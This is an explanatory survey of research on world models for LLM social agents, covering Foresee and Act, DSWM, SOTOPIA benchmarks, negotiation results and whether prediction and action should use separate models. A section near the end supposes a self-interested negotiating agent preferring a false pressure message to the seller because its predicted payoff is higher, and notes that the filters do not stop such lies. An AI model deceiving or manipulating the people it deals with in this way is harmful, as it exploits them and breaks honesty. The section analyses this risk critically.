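In the first version of their paper, from August 2025, Zhou and colleagues described a loop with a fixed number, $N$, of **refinement rounds**, each a single pass of predicting and revising. They tested it only with $N = 1$. With two rounds, the world model would also predict the seller's reaction to "Would you take 120?", and the acting model could revise the message again.

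Adding rounds is different from lengthening the horizon, although both add simulations. Every round starts from the same point in the real conversation and stops at the seller's next reply, so two rounds test two versions of one message. A horizon of two would follow one message through the seller's reply, the buyer's next message and the seller's reply to that. Extra rounds would make the agent less likely to send an untested message, but they wouldn't rule it out, because if the acting model changes the message in the last revision, the agent sends the new version without simulating it.

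The later version drops the repetitions and describes a single one-step prediction, which is what the experiments had tested all along. Zhou and colleagues leave longer rollouts to future work.

The claim about results also became narrower. The first version reported consistent gains. A revision dated February 2026 still used the word "consistently", although the same paragraph noted that one acting model could do worse with predictions than without. The paper now claims that performance improves in most pairings of acting model and world model. This fits the data better, and it means that someone who adds a world model to an agent can't assume it will help.

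### The test on SOTOPIA-hard

To test the loop in conversation, Zhou and colleagues ran 100 simulations from SOTOPIA-hard for each model, with GPT-4o always playing the partner. The models were o3, o1, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each served as both acting model and world model, which allows sixteen possible pairings, including those in which one model does both jobs. The baseline for each pairing was the acting model's goal score without a world model.

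The largest improvement was 18%. That would be about 1.1 points on a goal score of 6.01, which GPT-4.1 got as the acting model, and about 0.8 points on Llama 4 Maverick's 4.52. Most pairings improved by less, and some did not change or got worse. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, could lose points when o1 made the predictions. Zhou and colleagues think that o1's predictions were useful and that Llama 4 Maverick failed to use them in its decisions. The revision prompt may have contributed, since it tells the acting model to rely on the prediction and to write something new.

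The 18% figure needs some caution because it is the best of sixteen results, and goal scores vary a lot between conversations. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two independent averages of 100 conversations has a standard error of about 0.4. A true gain of half a point could then easily show up as one point in some pairings and as nothing in others, so the largest gain would probably overstate the benefit. The rise in scores across most pairings is better evidence than the size of the largest gain, though pairings with the same acting model share a baseline and so aren't independent tests.

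The fixed partner makes the comparison fair but limits what the result covers. All the world models had to predict the behavior of GPT-4o, a language model whose training had made it polite and cooperative. A world model that is also a language model may predict such a partner more easily than it would a person selling a television. When Sun and colleagues reran Foresee and Act with newer models in all the roles, the goal score rose by only 4%, from 3.44 to 3.58, and the believability rating fell from 8.49 to 7.86.

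### Cooperation and competition

Zhou and colleagues also asked whether lookahead helps more when two characters want the same thing or when their goals conflict. They ran 100 simulations of each kind, with o1 as the acting model and o3 as the world model. In a typical cooperative task, two people try to find out whether they have a friend in common, while in a typical competitive one they negotiate the trade of a television for a laptop.

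The agent did better with the world model in both settings, and the gain was larger in the competitive one. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the agent's ability to anticipate an opponent's moves and respond strategically. That is plausible, because a partner who also wants to find the common friend will tell the agent what it needs to know if asked. A seller has a reason to hide the lowest price they would accept, and an offer can't be taken back, so it helps to predict the seller's reaction before making one.

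There are other possible explanations. If the agent already scores high in the cooperative tasks, it has less room to improve there, so the gain will be smaller however useful the predictions are. Revising a careless first draft may also help more in competitive tasks. A buyer whose opening offer gives away their limit loses money immediately, while a clumsy question about mutual friends only wastes a turn. The comparison also used only one pair of models, and results varied so much across the sixteen pairings on SOTOPIA-hard that another pair might not show the same pattern.

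The trade of the television for the laptop is also only partly competitive, since both sides lose if they fail to agree. An agent that anticipates its opponent well may therefore do better by finding terms that suit both. One player's goal score can't show whether a better result came at the partner's expense.

### A second draft without a prediction

Besides having a prediction, an agent that uses Foresee and Act differs from one that acts at once in several ways that could each raise its goal score. It writes its message twice, and the second time its prompt includes its own draft and an explicit request to achieve its goal better. It also gets text from another model, which in some pairings is the stronger of the two.

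In the television sale, for example, suppose someone gives the acting model its draft, "I can offer 170 dollars", and asks it to write a version that better achieves its goal. Even without a simulated seller, the model may well lower the offer to 120 dollars because 170 is its entire budget. That improvement would come from checking the draft, not from the world model.

Separating these causes requires a version in which the acting model revises its draft with the same prompt but without the predicted state. Zhou and colleagues report no such version. In the conversations, their only baseline is the agent without a world model, which writes each message once. The results support the claim that the whole procedure helps in most pairings, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from the prediction.

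Some indirect evidence suggests that the content of the prediction matters. If the improvement came only from writing a second draft, the results should depend little on which model wrote the prediction, so large differences between world models with the same acting model would count against this explanation. But each average covers 100 simulations, so only large differences would stand out from chance.

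Pham and colleagues did include the corresponding control for selection, a version called "Candidates only" in which the acting model drafts up to four actions and picks one without any predictions. In simulated negotiations between customers and businesses such as restaurants, this raised the average benefit to the customer from 180.0 to 195.5, on a scale based on the value of the purchase and its price. Adding the trained world model and the filter that uses its predictions raised the benefit to 272.8. Most of the improvement depended on the predictions, but without the control it would have looked as if all of it did.

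Drafting several candidates had a small effect on the two benchmarks that the world model hadn't seen in training. "Candidates only" beat acting immediately on seven of eight measures, mostly by narrow margins, and did slightly worse on the eighth, which counts privacy violations.

In the negotiations, Foresee and Act reached 188.0, slightly more than acting at once and slightly less than choosing among drafts without prediction. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs. This result doesn't show whether prediction helps revision, because choosing among four drafts is a different task from rewriting one.

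Researchers could easily test whether the prediction itself helps by running the revision prompt without it, and again with a prediction taken from a different conversation, which would keep the prompt equally long but make the prediction's content useless. If the agent did as well with either of these as with the real prediction, the benefit of Foresee and Act would come from having the model reread its message before sending it, and the extra compute used for prediction would be unnecessary.

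## One predicted reply or several, and how to choose

Foresee and Act gives the acting model one predicted reply to its draft. Even when that reply is the most likely one, it can lead the agent to the worse action. Pham and colleagues give the example of a seller who can ask for 90 or 80 dollars. The buyer accepts 90 with probability 0.6 and 80 with probability 0.9, and otherwise leaves. Acceptance is the most likely reply to both prices, so a world model that predicts only the most likely reply makes 90 look better. But asking for 90 brings in 0.6 × 90 = 54 dollars on average, less than the 0.9 × 80 = 72 dollars from asking for 80.

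The prediction of the most likely reply is already correct, so making it more accurate wouldn't help. The seller also needs to know how often the buyer replies differently and how much that costs. Simulating one random reply to each price doesn't solve the problem either, because the simulated buyer accepts 90 in 60% of cases, and the seller asks for 90 each time this happens.

The answer also depends on what the seller wants to maximize. The figures of 54 and 72 dollars are revenue. If the seller can return an unsold item for the 60 dollars it cost, the two prices earn the same average profit (0.6 × 30 = 0.9 × 20 = 18 dollars). If the refund is larger than 60 dollars, asking for 90 is better.

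### The expected value of an action

Pham and colleagues built a world model called DSWM, short for Distributional Social World Model. For each candidate action, it writes several possible replies, each standing for a cluster of similar ones, such as acceptances or counteroffers. It gives each cluster a probability and an average outcome. The expected value of the action is then

$$\hat{v}_{j,h}(a) = \sum_k p_k\, \mu_{k,j,h}$$

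Here $a$ is the candidate action and $p_k$ is the probability of a reply from cluster $k$. The index $j$ is an outcome measure, such as money or the effect on the relationship, and $h$ is when it is measured, either right after the reply or at the end of the interaction. The average outcome in cluster $k$ is $\mu_{k,j,h}$. An extra cluster without a description can hold any remaining replies, so the probabilities add up to one.

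The earlier calculation for the used television, which valued an opening offer of 120 dollars at 16 dollars, has the same form. One cluster contains sellers who make a counteroffer, and the other contains those who walk away. The 16 dollars is a final value. Right after the reply, both clusters have a value of zero because there has been no sale yet, so an agent that looked only at the immediate value would see no difference between a counteroffer and a seller who has left.

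*Deal or No Deal?* (2017) had a negotiating program choose what to say using random rollouts, which simulate possible continuations of the conversation, a method taken from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. DSWM does the repeated simulation during training, so in use it writes one summary per candidate action.

### Fifty continuations from the same moment

To make training examples, Pham and colleagues save the complete state of a simulated conversation just before the agent acts. They then run the same candidate action 50 times, restoring the saved state before each repeat, and the partners respond each time. For some saved states, they continue all 50 conversations to the end to get final outcomes, while for others they stop after the reply and get only immediate ones. A program calculates outcomes such as prices and revenue, and a judge model rates less concrete ones, such as the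 partner's trust.

The program then sorts the 50 replies by type of action, so that "Deal at 130" and "How about 130?" don't end up together because of their similar wording. Within each type, it groups replies with similar meanings. If 31 of 50 simulated sellers respond to an offer of 120 with a counteroffer, 12 accept and 7 leave, the estimated probabilities are 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14. A sample this small often does not include rare replies. A reply that occurs once in a hundred conversations has about a 60% chance of not appearing in any of the 50.

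The restored states also keep the partner's private goals. The 50 simulated sellers all have the same lowest price and reason for selling, so their replies differ only by chance. The world model is given only the information the buyer has, so it can learn that similar-looking sellers have different limits only from examples across different conversations. Pham and colleagues don't test separately how well it learns this, although a buyer's uncertainty is largely about what kind of seller they face.

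The world model itself is small, with 4 billion parameters, and its training has two stages. In the first, it learns to reproduce the summaries from 12,247 examples. This kind of imitation penalizes a prediction that describes the same replies in other words or groups them differently. The second stage therefore uses reinforcement learning. The model writes eight predictions for the same input, a program compares each one with the real continuations, and training makes the better predictions more likely. The reward for a prediction is a weighted sum of five scores:

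| Weight | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | How closely the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies |
| 0.30 | How accurate the predicted outcomes are |
| 0.20 | The share of real replies that match one of the predicted ones |
| 0.10 | The share of the predicted probability that falls on replies that actually occurred |
| 0.05 | Variety, which falls if the prediction contains near-duplicates |

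An unusable output, for example one that leaves out a requested measure, gets a reward of zero.

### Two filters before the final choice

In use, the acting model proposes up to four candidate actions, and DSWM normally predicts four clusters of replies for each. Two filters then remove some of the candidates. The first removes any candidate whose predicted constraint cost, which covers outcomes the agent should keep to a minimum, such as leaking secrets, is more than 0.02 above the lowest among the candidates. The second removes any candidate if another is at least as good on every relevant measure and better on at least one.

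The acting model receives the expected values for each candidate and the two most likely replies with their probabilities. It also receives a combined score for each candidate that passed the filters. It picks one of these candidates, but doesn't have to pick the one with the highest score.

How much choice this leaves the acting model depends on the task. In the price negotiations, only the agent's own payoff counts, so the second filter keeps just the candidate with the highest predicted payoff, or several if they tie. In SOTOPIA, all seven dimensions count equally, and if one candidate is better for the goal and another for the relationship, both pass.

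### Results in five environments

Pham and colleagues trained DSWM in three environments: SOTOPIA, AgentSense (social scenes based on film and television scripts), and the price negotiations between customers and businesses. They tested it on new scenarios from all three and in two environments it hadn't seen. In ProMediate, the agent mediates between parties who disagree. In *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three to five agents have to share information without leaking secrets. The agents in these tests ran on Ministral 3 14B, MiniMax H3 and Claude Sonnet 5, none of which had produced any training data.

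The table shows the average benefit to the customer in the price negotiations, when the agent plays the customer:

| Method | What the agent uses | Customer's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actor alone | No candidates or predictions | 179.98 |
| Foresee and Act | One predicted state, then a revision | 188.03 |
| Candidates only | Up to four candidates, no predictions | 195.46 |
| Single future | One predicted reply and outcome per candidate | 206.05 |
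| Direct expectation | Expected values, without any replies | 208.68 |
| GDP-Zero | A tree search with prompted simulations | 239.25 |
| Sampled futures | Averages over 30 predicted continuations per candidate | 255.56 |
| DSWM, first training stage only | Clusters of replies | 261.28 |
| DSWM, both stages | Clusters of replies | 272.82 |

Each figure is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation between 7 and 13.

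Predicting one future added about 11 points over choosing among candidates without predictions, and predicting 30 futures added 60. This is good evidence for considering several replies, because both methods used the same small model, simulated conversations and amount of training. The comparison with GDP-Zero and with Foresee and Act is less even, because neither had any training for these environments, while DSWM was trained on other negotiations of the same kind.

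Direct expectation scored more than 50 points lower than DSWM after the same first stage of training. This is surprising because the filter uses only expected payoffs in these negotiations, so a model that predicts those directly should do as well as one that predicts clusters and averages them. The acting model rarely had a choice to make, so the descriptions of replies can't have helped it choose. DSWM's estimates were more accurate, with an average error of 0.139 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.171 for direct expectation. One plausible explanation is that a small model estimates an average more accurately if it first writes out the cases being averaged.

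Across all five environments, DSWM had the best average on 13 of 15 measures. One exception was the accuracy of answers to questions about information in AgentSense, where Foresee and Act scored 0.95 and DSWM scored 0.88. The other was the rate of privacy violations, where DSWM did better before reinforcement learning than after it. Some of the measures overlap, so the count of 13 makes the evidence look broader than it is. For instance, SOTOPIA's overall score includes the goal score, and one SOTOPIA-ToM score combines four others.

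The mediation results are the weakest. On a scale from −1 to 1, consensus between the parties rose by 0.0628 with DSWM, barely more than the 0.0616 gain when the agent chose among candidates without predictions. With a single predicted future, consensus rose by 0.0452, less than the 0.0576 for an agent that acted at once. The judge still rated the mediator's intelligence much higher with DSWM (4.33 out of 5) than with candidates only (3.32).

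In a separate experiment, Pham and colleagues compared DSWM with the 30 sampled futures, using 300 pairs of conversations in each environment. DSWM did better in four environments, but in mediation the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

### Taking the prediction apart

The researchers then removed or changed parts of the prediction and the selection procedure, without retraining the model:

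| Version | Customer's benefit | SOTOPIA goal | AgentSense goal | Consensus change | SOTOPIA-ToM combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 272.82 | 8.21 | 0.72 | 0.0628 | 0.2508 |
| Most likely reply only | 243.85 | 7.87 | 0.67 | 0.0526 | 0.2187 |
| Equal probabilities | 254.60 | 8.16 | 0.68 | 0.0552 | 0.2295 |
| No text of replies | 272.82 | 8.02 | 0.63 | 0.0574 | 0.2348 |
| Expected values only | 272.82 | 7.98 | 0.60 | 0.0511 | 0.2306 |
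| No filters | 263.20 | 8.09 | 0.70 | 0.0588 | 0.2214 |
| Automatic choice of the highest score | 272.82 | 7.96 | 0.69 | 0.0567 | 0.2391 |

Performance fell in every environment when the agent kept only the most likely reply, which repeats the mistake of the seller who asks for 90 dollars. In the price negotiations, though, the agent still did about 48 points better than with candidates only, out of a total gain of 77, so most of the gain there didn't depend on the other predicted replies. This version also did much better than the model trained to predict a single future (206.05), probably because the outcome attached to the most likely reply is an estimated average over many conversations.

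Treating all the replies as equally likely lowered the customer's benefit by 18 points but made almost no difference in SOTOPIA. Randomly shuffling the probabilities among the replies was worse than making them equal in all five environments, and it reduced the customer's benefit to 209.53 and the SOTOPIA goal score to 7.36. Small errors mattered much less. Mixing one quarter of the shuffled probabilities with three quarters of the original ones left the customer's benefit at 265.73.

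Including the text of the predicted replies helped most in AgentSense, and it helped in every other environment except the price negotiations, where the filter usually leaves one candidate. In one SOTOPIA scene, Mia has a dog that is sensitive to noise, and her neighbor Sophia wants some trees trimmed before her daughter visits. The four candidates included trimming the trees at night and booking a certified arborist for a quieter time, and their combined scores ranged only from 0.716 to 0.720. With all the information, the acting model chose the arborist, which also led to the best result. Without the text, it chose trimming at night, which had the highest expected goal score. This is only one scene, but it suggests that the text is most useful when the candidates' scores are nearly equal.

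When the program picked the option with the highest combined score, instead of letting the acting model choose, the SOTOPIA goal score fell by 0.25, and results were also worse in mediation and SOTOPIA-ToM. The difference in AgentSense was too small to be sure of. The acting model's own choice therefore helps when several measures matter.

### Untested probabilities

A model's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a probability of 0.6 happen about 60% of the time. Pham and colleagues did not test DSWM's calibration. The experiments with equal and shuffled probabilities show that DSWM's probabilities contain useful information, but those probabilities could still be consistently too high or too low.

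This matters most when two actions have similar expected values. In the opening example, asking for 80 dollars is better if the buyer's real chance of accepting is above 54/80 = 0.675. A prediction of 0.9 can therefore be quite wrong and still lead to the right choice, but if the real chance is 0.65, the seller should ask for 90. To check calibration, researchers would need new conversations and events they can identify regardless of wording, such as whether the partner accepts or leaves.

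Without special training, language models seem poor at judging whether their predictions about a partner are right. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), negotiating agents guessed their partner's top priority and stated how confident they were. Their confidence averaged 0.537 when they were right and 0.520 when they were wrong. DSWM may do better because it learns its probabilities from observed frequencies, but those frequencies come from language models, and its tests also used only language models as partners.

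Another problem is that the predicted final outcomes are based on training conversations in which the agent continued without a world model. In practice, the agent consults DSWM again on every turn. If this makes it a better negotiator, an opening that is predicted to be risky may be fine.

### Whose outcome counts

The expected-value formula works for any outcome measure, so someone has to choose which one the agent should maximize. In the price negotiations, Pham and colleagues use the payoff of the side the agent represents. They report the customer's benefit when the agent is the customer and the business's revenue when it is the business, but not what the other side received in the same conversations. So the rise in the customer's benefit could come from finding deals that suit both sides, from paying less for the same thing, or both.

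A purely self-interested agent will compromise if it correctly predicts that holding out is unlikely to bring more. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) studied agents negotiating a meeting time. The first agent scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for another acceptable slot, and 0 for a slot it wanted to avoid or for no meeting. When it tried to persuade Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude offered a slot acceptable to both sides in 94% of the runs, yet 62% of the runs ended without a meeting and only 1% ended on the preferred slot. Accepting the compromise would have scored 0.5, and holding out almost never scored more.

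An agent can also aim for the average of both parties' goals. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, do this when they create training data. Their model writes two guesses about the participants' mental states and two possible messages for each guess. The program simulates up to four further turns after each message, and a judge scores both participants from 0 to 10:

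$$\hat{S} = \tfrac{1}{2}(S_{\text{target}} + S_{\text{partner}})$$

The target is the agent being trained. Messages with an average score of at least 9 become training examples. If none scores that high, the best one is used. Hwang and colleagues reason that a successful conversation should help both sides.

In the television sale, averaging the buyer's and seller's gains would change the buyer's strategy. At any price $p$ between 140 and 170 dollars, the buyer gains $170 - p$ and the seller gains $p - 140$, so the average gain from a sale is 15 dollars regardless of the price. Suppose that an offer of 160 leads to a sale at that price 95% of the time. The offer is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.50 dollars to the buyer, compared with 16 dollars for opening at 120. But the expected average gain is 0.95 × 15 = 14.25 dollars for offering 160 and only 0.8 × 15 = 12 dollars for opening at 120. An agent that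 maximizes the average would therefore offer 160, even though opening at 120 is better for the buyer it represents.

Results from Hwang and colleagues show that the average goal score of an agent and its partner can rise while the score of one of them falls. On SOTOPIA's hard tasks, they compared their trained agent with an untrained one that also wrote down mental states before speaking. With a 3-billion-parameter agent and a 32-billion-parameter partner, training raised the average from 5.28 to 5.40, but the agent's own score fell from 3.63 to 3.48. With a 7-billion-parameter agent and the same partner, the agent's score rose from 3.77 to 4.14 and the average only from 5.83 to 5.86, so the partner's score fell by about 0.3. These differences are small.

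### A goal with secrets to keep

Another approach lets the agent pursue its goal but restricts what it may do on the way. SOTOPIA-ToM tests this for privacy in 160 workplace scenarios from eight sectors, including healthcare and finance. Each agent knows some facts it should share and others it must keep secret, and it can send public messages or private ones to chosen recipients. In one scenario, a manager, a human resources officer and a finance officer plan layoffs. The human resources officer must not reveal that a particular employee is on protected leave.

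The benchmark's violation rate is

$$\text{CPV} = \min\left(\frac{V}{P},\, 1\right)$$

$V$ is the number of violations and $P$ is the number of private facts. A violation occurs when an agent publicly reveals a fact from its secret list, or when information reaches an agent that isn't supposed to have it, including through a private message. Each repeated leak counts as another violation. If the agents hold ten private facts and one fact leaks three times, the rate is 0.3, although nine facts are still secret.

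An agent could avoid all violations by saying nothing, so the benchmark also measures three other things. These are whether agents share what they should (DA), whether they ask the right colleague for what they need (IA), and how quickly they get it (EFF). All of them range from 0 to 1, and the combined score is

$$\text{InfoMgmt} = \big[\text{DA} \cdot \text{IA} \cdot (1 - \text{CPV}) \cdot \text{EFF}\big]^{1/4}$$

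The score multiplies its parts, so doing well on the others can't make up for doing very badly on one. GPT-5 did best of the six models YS and colleagues tested, with 0.62. The models were generally weakest at asking questions. In about 80% of cases where an agent failed to request something properly, it had never asked for it at all.

Keeping track of what others know and want can reduce leaks. GPT-4o had a violation rate of 9.2% with a basic prompt and 2.7% when it kept a running record of the other agents' knowledge, aims and beliefs. YS and colleagues also tested a record of the same size and structure that covered only the model's own plans, and the rate was 7.1%. So most of the improvement came from tracking the other agents rather than from taking notes. For GPT-5, tracking the other agents hardly helped (8.1% without the record and 7.6% with it). A prompt to check each message for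 secrets before sending it worked better (3.8%).

Pham and colleagues used their own version of SOTOPIA-ToM, so their scores aren't comparable with these. An agent that acted immediately had a violation rate of 0.349. With DSWM the rate was 0.245, equivalent to about one violation for every four private facts. The DSWM rate had been 0.228 after the first training stage. Reinforcement learning then improved the combined score but made leaks slightly more frequent.

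With a combined score of this kind, it also matters whether the agent averages over possible futures before or after scoring them. Suppose there are no leaks and EFF is 1. Action A leads either to DA = 1.0 and IA = 0.2 or to the reverse, with equal probability. Action B leads to 0.8 and 0.4 or the reverse, also with equal probability. Both actions have an average DA and an average IA of 0.6, so scoring the averages gives both 0.775. Scoring each future first and then averaging gives 0.669 for A and 0.752 for B, because A always leaves either DA or IA at 0.2. DSWM can make this calculation from its clusters, but a model that predicts only expected values can't. In a separate test, scoring before averaging raised the combined score from 0.237 to 0.246.

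### Predicting people in order to manipulate them

A buyer's agent that suspects the seller is in a hurry might offer to collect the television tonight, which would suit both sides. It could also use the same prediction to pressure the seller by writing, falsely, "I'm about to buy another one for 130." If the world model predicts that this message leads to a sale at 142 dollars with probability 0.8, the message is worth 0.8 × 28 = 22.40 dollars to the buyer, more than the 16 dollars for the honest opening. An agent that considers only its own payoff would prefer the lie. To make the formula count against the lie, someone has to include honesty or the seller's interests in what the agent measures.

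Pham and colleagues acknowledge that a model like theirs could help an agent pressure or manipulate people. They say people should consent to any use that involves them and be told that an AI is taking part, and that the agent's objectives should account for the other side's interests. Hwang and colleagues mention scams, political persuasion and social media bots as possible misuses. They call for regulation and public education, and recommend that AI systems identify themselves clearly and avoid human names and avatars.

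With disclosure, the seller would know to be careful because the buyer's messages come from a program, but wouldn't know that the program has guessed the flat must be empty by tomorrow. Consent has the same weakness if people don't know what the agent will try to infer about them.

DSWM's filters don't fill this gap, and Pham and colleagues state that the filters are not safety mechanisms. The filters rely on predictions, which can be wrong. The constraint filter also compares candidates only with each other, so if all four leak secrets, the one with the lowest predicted violation rate still passes. An action with a small chance of serious harm can pass too, because a 1% chance of the maximum violation rate adds only 0.01 to the expected rate, which is within the allowed margin of 0.02. The only active constraint in the five environments was the privacy violation rate in SOTOPIA-ToM, so no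 constraint applied to profitable lies in the price negotiations.

Including the other side's interests would be technically simple. DSWM keeps its outcome measures separate, so a designer could give some weight to the partner's payoff or to the partner's trust, which the judge already rated for some of the training data. In the price negotiations, only the agent's own payoff had weight, so it isn't known how much of the customer's gain would remain if the business's interests also counted.

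## One model or two: separating prediction from action

In Foresee and Act, one language model can both write the message and predict the seller's reaction. **Decoupling** means giving these two jobs to different models. In the television sale, GPT-4.1 might draft an offer, o3 might predict the seller's reaction, and GPT-4.1 would then decide what to send.

An agent built on a single model can still look ahead. The model can propose an offer in response to one prompt and predict the seller's reaction in response to another. Alternatively, developers can simulate many conversations beforehand and train the model on the messages that worked well. The trained model then makes its offer without simulating the seller.

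| Arrangement | Who predicts the reply during the conversation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two models | A separate world model | Foresee and Act with o1 acting and o3 predicting |
| One model in two roles | The acting model, with a second prompt | Foresee and Act with o3 in both roles |
| Lookahead absorbed in training | No model simulates the reply | ToMAgent, a trained agent described below |

### The argument for a second model

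The argument for decoupling has three premises:

1. Predicting what others will do and choosing well oneself are different abilities.
2. Language models differ in which of these they are better at.
3. An acting model can use a prediction that another model wrote.

If all three are true, a developer should pair the best available predictor with the best available actor. Similarly, someone who reads people well but hates haggling can advise a friend who haggles well. This helps only if the friend isn't also the better judge of people, and likewise a second model can't improve the agent's results if one model is best at both prediction and action.

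Testing the argument requires separating the benefit of having a prediction from the benefit of getting it from someone else. Let $B_i$ be the goal score of acting model $i$ without a world model, and let $Y_{ij}$ be its score when model $j$ predicts for it. Then

$$Y_{ij} - B_i = (Y_{ii} - B_i) + (Y_{ij} - Y_{ii})$$

The first bracket is the actor's gain from its own predictions, and the second is its further gain from decoupling, which means using a separate model for prediction. Suppose an actor scores 6.0 alone, 6.5 with its own predictions and 6.6 with another model's. The total improvement is 10%, but switching to the other model added only 0.1 of the 0.6 points. The 18% that Zhou and colleagues report is an improvement over the actor's baseline, so it doesn't isolate the gain from decoupling.

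### Weak negotiators that predict well

The best evidence for the first two premises comes from the SOTOPIA-hard experiment. When acting without predictions, GPT-4.1 had a goal score of 6.01 and Llama 4 Maverick had 4.52. The two were almost equal as world models, with agents averaging 6.34 when given GPT-4.1's predictions and 6.36 when given Llama 4 Maverick's. Zhou and colleagues don't specify which acting models these averages cover. They conclude that representing a social situation and acting well in it are separate skills.

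The 1.5-point gap between the two models as actors is too large to be chance, since the standard error estimated earlier was about 0.4. Their tie as predictors is less certain. Even if each average covers all four acting models, and therefore 400 conversations, one could be a better predictor than the other by 0.4 points.

The tie may also have occurred because the partner was always GPT-4o, which could be so easy to predict that a mediocre world model does as well as a good one. Or the agents may have benefited mainly from rewriting their drafts, in which case all world models would produce similar results. We can't tell from the tie alone whether one of these explanations is right or the models are equally skilled.

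If the two models do predict equally well, GPT-4.1 would gain nothing from using Llama 4 Maverick's predictions, and Llama 4 Maverick could use its own predictions instead of GPT-4.1's. The first premise would be true, but it wouldn't justify combining this pair, because neither is the better predictor. A developer could still save money by letting the cheaper model predict.

### Passing state records between models

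A second line of evidence comes from the question-answering benchmarks, where one model writes the S3AP record of a story and another answers questions from it. On the 600 questions of ParaToMi, o1 scored as follows:

| Who wrote the record | o1's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No record | 83.5% |
| o1 | 93.3% |
| o3 | 93.2% |
| o3-mini | 94.3% |

One percentage point is six questions, so the three writers are about equally helpful. Using o3-mini as the writer can therefore save money, since it is a smaller model. The result also supports the third premise, because o1 benefited as much from other models' records as from its own. Zhou and colleagues report finding no such transfer between models with other prompting methods.

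Without a record, o3-mini answered 81.7% of the same questions correctly, only slightly fewer than o1. The two were about equally good on this benchmark, so this isn't a case of a weak model improving a strong one's performance. The result shows that writing the record and answering the question can be split between two models without harm, but not that the split is better than having o1 do both.

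The researchers also gave o1's records to six other models. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost, with o1 for comparison. The last column shows results on ConfAIde, in which a model summarizes 200 meetings and must include the key details without revealing private information to outsiders.

| Model that used o1's records | ParaToMi | HiToM | MMToM-QA | FANToM | ConfAIde |
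|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | +9.8 | +1.0 | +3.6 | +11.3 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o | +6.7 | +9.0 | +4.0 | +7.6 | +5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +3.9 | +10.0 | +3.8 | +9.4 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | +9.0 | −7.0 | −0.3 | +9.5 | +0.5 |
| o3 | −0.8 | −4.0 | +0.7 | +15.1 | +6.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.5 | −4.0 | +1.0 | +5.7 | −2.5 |
| o3-mini | +4.6 | −2.0 | −3.3 | +9.4 | −3.0 |

Excluding o1's own row, scores rose in 21 of 30 cases and fell in nine. So records usually transfer, but the same record can help one model and hinder another. On HiToM, o1's records raised DeepSeek-R1 from 42% to 52% and lowered GPT-4.1 from 83% to 76%. Part of this is probably chance, since HiToM has only 100 questions. But the two models with the lowest scores gained most, while four of the five that already answered at least 72% correctly did slightly worse. A model that can work out the answer unaided may be misled by a mistake in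 another model's record.

FANToM is the exception. Every model gained there, and o3 gained most, even though it was already the best of the seven without a record and the notes came from an older model. People often join and leave FANToM's conversations, and a model gets credit only if it answers every question about a conversation correctly. An explicit list of who heard what may help even a strong reasoner keep track of so much.

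All of this concerns records of stories that have already happened. A buyer's agent has to predict what the seller will do next and then choose an offer, with no correct answer to check it against. A model could be good at recording that the seller said "collection only" but poor at predicting whether the seller will accept 120 dollars.

### The sixteen pairings

On SOTOPIA-hard, Zhou and colleagues tested whether actual predictions transfer between models. In four of the sixteen pairings of actor and world model, the same model served as both, and the other twelve used two different models.

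Such a grid allows three comparisons. Comparing world models with the same actor shows how much the choice of predictor matters. Comparing how much different actors improve with the same world model shows which of them can use its predictions. The difference between an actor's performance with its own predictions and with another model's is the second bracket in the formula above, the gain from decoupling alone.

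The discussion of the results mostly covers the first two comparisons. The main evidence against the third premise is the drop in Llama 4 Maverick's score when o1 made the predictions. With 100 conversations per pairing, a small drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, the premise is false for at least that actor.

An accurate prediction can make a weak negotiator do worse than it would have with no prediction. Suppose the world model correctly predicts that the seller will find 120 dollars low but will think the buyer is serious. A good negotiator keeps the price and adds "I can collect it tonight." A weaker one notices only that the offer is low, and raises it to 170.

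This also makes it harder to choose a pair. If some actors misuse predictions that help others, the best actor and the best predictor may not make the best pair, and a developer with eight models would have to try all 64 pairings. If every actor benefited equally from a good prediction, the developer could test each model once as an actor and once as a predictor, sixteen tests in all, and pair the best actor with the best predictor.

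The clearest numbers for the third comparison come from the website experiments by Gu and colleagues described earlier. GPT-4o gained 6.0 percentage points from using its own predictions, and 1.7 points less when it used those of the small trained model. The difference is four of 233 tasks, so it may be chance, but there is no sign that a second model helped GPT-4o more than its own predictions did. The small model still provided most of the benefit at a fraction of GPT-4o's size.

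### Practical reasons for and against

A second model can be practical even if it doesn't improve the agent's decisions. Developers often can't retrain the acting model because they rent it from a company that doesn't release the weights. But they can train a small open model to predict and attach it to the actor of their choice. DSWM, a model of this kind, worked with three different actors.

Speed is another reason to separate prediction from action. In *Imagine, Don't Narrate*, Platnick, Alirezaie and Rahnama argue that agents can't yet steer a social interaction in real time, because they would have to predict how things like trust and resistance will change within a single conversational turn. Writing out possible futures word by word is too slow for that. A specialized predictor could skip the text and output, for example, a number for a seller's trust after each possible offer. The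 acting model still has to produce language, so this approach leads naturally to two models. However, it would lose the descriptions of replies that helped DSWM's actors choose between candidates with similar scores.

Separating prediction from action also makes the predictor easier to inspect and replace. If the buyer overpays, the developer can check the predicted record to see whether the world model expected the wrong reply or the actor drew the wrong conclusion. If the prediction was at fault, the developer can replace the world model and keep the same negotiator. Zhou and colleagues designed S3AP so that people can read the record directly and test the writing of records separately from reasoning with them. They add that records of mental states raise privacy concerns and may misrepresent certain groups, but that such problems are easier to find in a structured record than inside a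 black box. Most of these advantages don't require two models, since one model in two roles leaves the same readable record, but a developer needs two to change the predictor without changing the negotiator.

Foresee and Act makes at least three model calls per turn, to propose, predict and revise, whether one model or two answer them. An agent that acts at once makes one. The extra calls come from predicting during the conversation, so they are no reason to avoid using a second model. An agent can look ahead without them only if it learned to do so in training.

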